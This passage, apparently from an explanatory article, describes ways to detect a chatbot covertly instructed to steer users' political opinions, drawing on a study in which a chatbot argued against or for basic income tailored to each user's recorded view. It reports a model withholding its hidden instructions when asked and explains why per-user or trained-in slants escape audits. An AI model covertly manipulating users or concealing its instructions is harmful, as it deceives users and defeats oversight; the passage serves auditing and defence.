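The woman could make a second record by writing down her opinion and reasons before she opens the chatbot. Say she rates her support for the tram at 50 out of 100, meaning undecided, and lists less traffic as a reason for it and cost as a reason against it. After the chat, she rates it at 30, and her reasons are cost overruns and the number of buses the money would buy.

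When she compares the two notes, she sees that she has moved 20 points, a shift she might otherwise miss, as the students who read about spanking missed theirs. She also sees which of her reasons are new. If she then searches the transcript, she may find that the chatbot raised both new reasons and never discussed traffic. Traffic is perhaps the most useful clue, because she dropped that reason without hearing anything against it. She now knows what to look up before she writes to the council.

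She can't tell from the notes what she would have concluded without the slant. An even-handed chatbot might also have moved her to 30, and opinions drift a little by themselves. The chatbot could have steered her even if her score hadn't changed. If fair information would have taken her to 70, a chatbot that kept her at 50 has steered her by 20 points.

Saved opinions are much more informative when they come from many people and the study has a control group. Velez and colleagues had up to six earlier measurements of each participant's view of basic income. Using these to account for differences that existed before the trial made the comparison with the control group more precise.

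Keeping such a note has risks. Stating a view may commit a person to it, as Jakesch and colleagues feared. A company that can read saved opinions could also argue against them, as the chatbot in the eight-week trial did with each participant's recorded position. If the company could edit them too, the Swedish surveys suggest that users might not notice. The woman would therefore do better to keep her note on paper.

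### Asking the same questions again

Outsiders can look for a hidden instruction without knowing anything about individual users. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect when a chatbot begins to give different, more political answers to the same prompts. The auditors would write a fixed set of questions, send each one many times because the answers vary, and repeat this every few weeks. Raters who didn't know when each answer was collected would judge which side it favoured. Auditors can't rely on asking the chatbot about its instructions, since DeepSeek V3.2, one of the trial's two models, didn't reveal them when the researchers asked in tests.

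An auditor's choice of questions strongly affects how many conversations they need. At the trial's rate of about 3.4% of conversations, an auditor would have to sample 87 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention of basic income. If the questions offered openings that the chatbot used 30% of the time, nine conversations would be enough. One mention proves nothing, and showing that the rate had risen would take many more conversations. The auditor also has to guess the subject, although a general political slant would be easier to find than an instruction about one policy.

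This kind of audit needs only ordinary access to the chatbot and a store of earlier answers, and it doesn't intrude on users' privacy because the auditors write the questions. But if the chatbot was slanted from its first day, auditors would have no unslanted answers from it to compare against and would have to use other chatbots as a rough standard. A change in its answers might also come from an ordinary update to the model.

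Instructions tailored to individual users are even harder to detect. The trial's chatbot argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519. Much of the slant would cancel out in an average across all these users, and an auditor with a new account would have no recorded opinion for the chatbot to oppose.

### Replaying real conversations

In a replay audit, auditors run real user messages through the same model at least twice, with and without the suspected instruction, and compare the replies. Because everything else stays the same, a consistent difference must come from the instruction, so the auditors don't need a baseline from an earlier period without it.

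Velez and colleagues used replays to develop their hidden instruction. With the first draft, the chatbot raised basic income in 8 of 40 replayed conversations when told to argue for the policy, but in only 2 of 40 when told to argue against it. After revisions, the rates on 100 new opening messages were 30% and 23%. The gap was wider in live use than in these short tests: 29% of people with the favourable version and 16% of those with the unfavourable one had come across the subject within the first week. These figures count people and the test figures count conversations, so only the gaps are comparable. The subject came up in 3.4% of live conversations, far below the test rates, so an auditor shouldn't treat a replay as an estimate of how often users see the slant.

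Replays were better at predicting who would see more of it, as in the researchers' test of conversational openings, which used only the first four turns of each conversation. But a replay measures only how an instruction changes a chatbot's replies, so an experiment is still needed to find out how those replies affect users.

The woman asked about the price of buses because of what the chatbot had just told her. If a longer replay changes that reply, her question may no longer make sense, and the auditors must either stop there or have a program play her part. The auditors would also miss a slant that the company had trained into the model, because it would remain in both versions.

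An outsider would need the company's cooperation or a legal power to obtain the model and its instructions. The answers to repeated questions could give a regulator grounds to demand them, even if users noticed nothing and never complained.

The conversations are the most sensitive part, since people tell chatbots about their health, money and families. Removing names may not hide who someone is if she describes her street and job. The company could run the replays itself and publish only the totals, but outsiders would then have to trust the company they were auditing. Auditors could instead ask volunteers to donate their chats, though volunteers may not use chatbots as other people do.
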